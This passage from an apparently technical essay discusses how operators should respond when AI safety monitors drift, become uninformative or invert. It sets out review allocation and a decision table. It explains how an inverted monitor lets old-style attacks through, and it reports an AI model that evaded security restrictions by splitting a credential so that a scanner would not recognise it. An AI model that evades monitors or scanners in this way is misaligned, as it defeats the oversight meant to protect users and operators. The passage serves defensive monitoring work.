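Mixed traffic is a worse problem. If 1% of the traffic has inverted and the operator flips every score, the pooled AUROC falls from 0.913 to 0.087. The operator therefore needs to know which cases to flip. That is easy if the inversion affects one product or one language, but hard if it affects one attack style, because prompts don't come labeled by style. Flipping scores within a group also lets attackers in that group get through by returning to older methods. An old-style attack that used to score +1 now scores −3, and the system clears 98% of such attacks.

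The same objection applies when a monitor is inverted for one label but not for another. If the operator flipped the attention-based monitor because it ranks successful attacks below failed ones, its AUROC for telling harmful requests from benign ones would fall from 0.803 to 0.197.

Reversals can also be temporary. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* describes a forecasting model whose ranking inverted in one test period, the second half of 2010, when forecasts ten steps ahead had an AUROC of 0.137. Forecasts five steps ahead had an AUROC of 0.868 over the same months. The ranking broke down in only that one of the five test periods, so a forecaster who flipped the sign because of it would have been wrong in the others. The inputs looked ordinary throughout, so a monitor for covariate shift would not have detected the reversal or its end.

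When a monitor is found to be inverted, it is usually better to use both the original score and the flipped one. Raising an alarm when either score exceeds its own 0.5% threshold gives the two-sided alarm described earlier, which catches 28% of old-style attacks and 28% of inverted ones. The flipped score alone would catch 37% of the inverted attacks but almost none of the old-style ones. Although it is a poor basis for clearing anything, using it alone is defensible for ordering a review queue in a group that the operator can identify, while a replacement is in training and random reviews continue.

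### After an alarm and before the labels

A shift alarm usually arrives days or weeks before anyone can tell what has failed, and the size of the shift doesn't help them tell. In *When to Trust a PFN*, accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points on a hospital readmission dataset and fell by 8.9 on a tissue-image dataset, even though the measured shift was five times as large on the readmission dataset. Until labels arrive, the operator needs measures that do no harm whether the monitor is miscalibrated, uninformative or inverted, which rules out flipping the score or moving the threshold.

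Suspending automatic clearance passes this test. Clearing cases because they score low is dangerous if the monitor is inverted, of little value if it is uninformative and only a convenience if it is healthy. But a threshold of −1 normally clears about half the traffic, so suspending clearance leaves many more cases to review. If people can't review that many, a second monitor with different training can, and the system can clear the cases that both score as safe. If there is no second monitor, the operator can restrict what the affected users or agents may do.

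Alarms can stay on, because ignoring high scores would not reduce harm. If the number of alarms has jumped, sending the flagged episodes to a reviewer is better for users than blocking them all. The developer should immediately stop using the score in training, because storing episodes until a sound monitor is available is much easier than undoing what a model has learned.

Human reviewers should spend part of their time on randomly chosen cases. Suppose they can review 5,000 of 100,000 cases a day, and 1,000 of the 100,000 are harmful. The table shows how many harmful cases they would find.

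| Cases reviewed | Healthy or miscalibrated | Uninformative | Quiet inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores only | 617 | 50 | 0 |
| Random cases only | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Half of each | 495 | 50 | 26 |

If the monitor is sound, splitting the reviews means that reviewers find a fifth fewer harmful cases. Under the quiet inversion, however, they find 26 a day instead of none, and the random half also provides the labels needed for the diagnosis.

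These measures are disruptive if false alarms are frequent, as they were when Leong ran a shift detector on mixed traffic. An operator might therefore respond to a first alarm by increasing random review and halting training uses, then suspend clearance if a second signal supports the alarm. Suspending clearance at the first alarm is easier to justify for a monitor that guards against catastrophic misuse.

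Sometimes the right interim measure is to stop the monitored system itself. OpenAI did this with the long-task model mentioned earlier, which had got around security restrictions. In one case, the model split an access credential into pieces so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI then built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. Before restoring limited access, the company replayed a small set of the environments where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. A replay tests only known failures, and the model doesn't always repeat them, so it's also important to keep monitoring after the restart.

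### A decision table

| Finding | Alarms and blocking | Automatic clearing | Use in training | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift alarm, or too few labels to tell | Keep; review instead of blocking if alarms have jumped | Suspend, or require a second monitor to agree | Stop | Label a random sample |
| Missing scores that software has filled in | Keep for real scores | Never clear a case without a real score | Leave those episodes out | Fix the fault and test again |
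| Miscalibrated | Reset the threshold on current benign traffic | Resume after a test on labelled harmful cases | Resume once the ranking is confirmed | New thresholds |
| Degraded | Keep if recall still justifies the false alarms | Suspend unless a test on harmful cases supports it | Stop | Broader data, or a probe for the new kind of harm |
| Uninformative | Switch off | Stop | Stop | A new monitor, perhaps with other inputs |
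| Inverted in a group the operator can identify | Two-sided alarm in that group | Stop in that group | Stop in that group | Retrain with labels from the group |
| Inverted, but the group is unknown | Two-sided alarm everywhere | Stop everywhere | Stop | A second monitor, then retraining |
| Inverted only for the label that matters | Keep for the label it ranks correctly | Stop if clearing depends on the other label | Stop | Retrain on the right label |

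(A two-sided alarm needs benign scores to stay near the middle of the scale. In a noisy inversion they don't, so the operator should first recentre the alarm on current benign traffic.)

Different rows of the table can apply to the same monitor on different kinds of traffic. In the month of labelled traffic examined earlier, the monitor was healthy on chat and inverted on coding agents, and its state on documents was still unclear. The operator can leave the monitor unchanged on chat. For coding agents, they should stop clearing cases on the monitor's score, switch to a two-sided alarm and collect labels for retraining. All seven harmful coding-agent cases scored between −4.4 and −1.6. The original alarm caught none of them, and the two-sided alarm would have caught two. For documents, the first row applies until reviewers have found enough harmful ones to diagnose the monitor.
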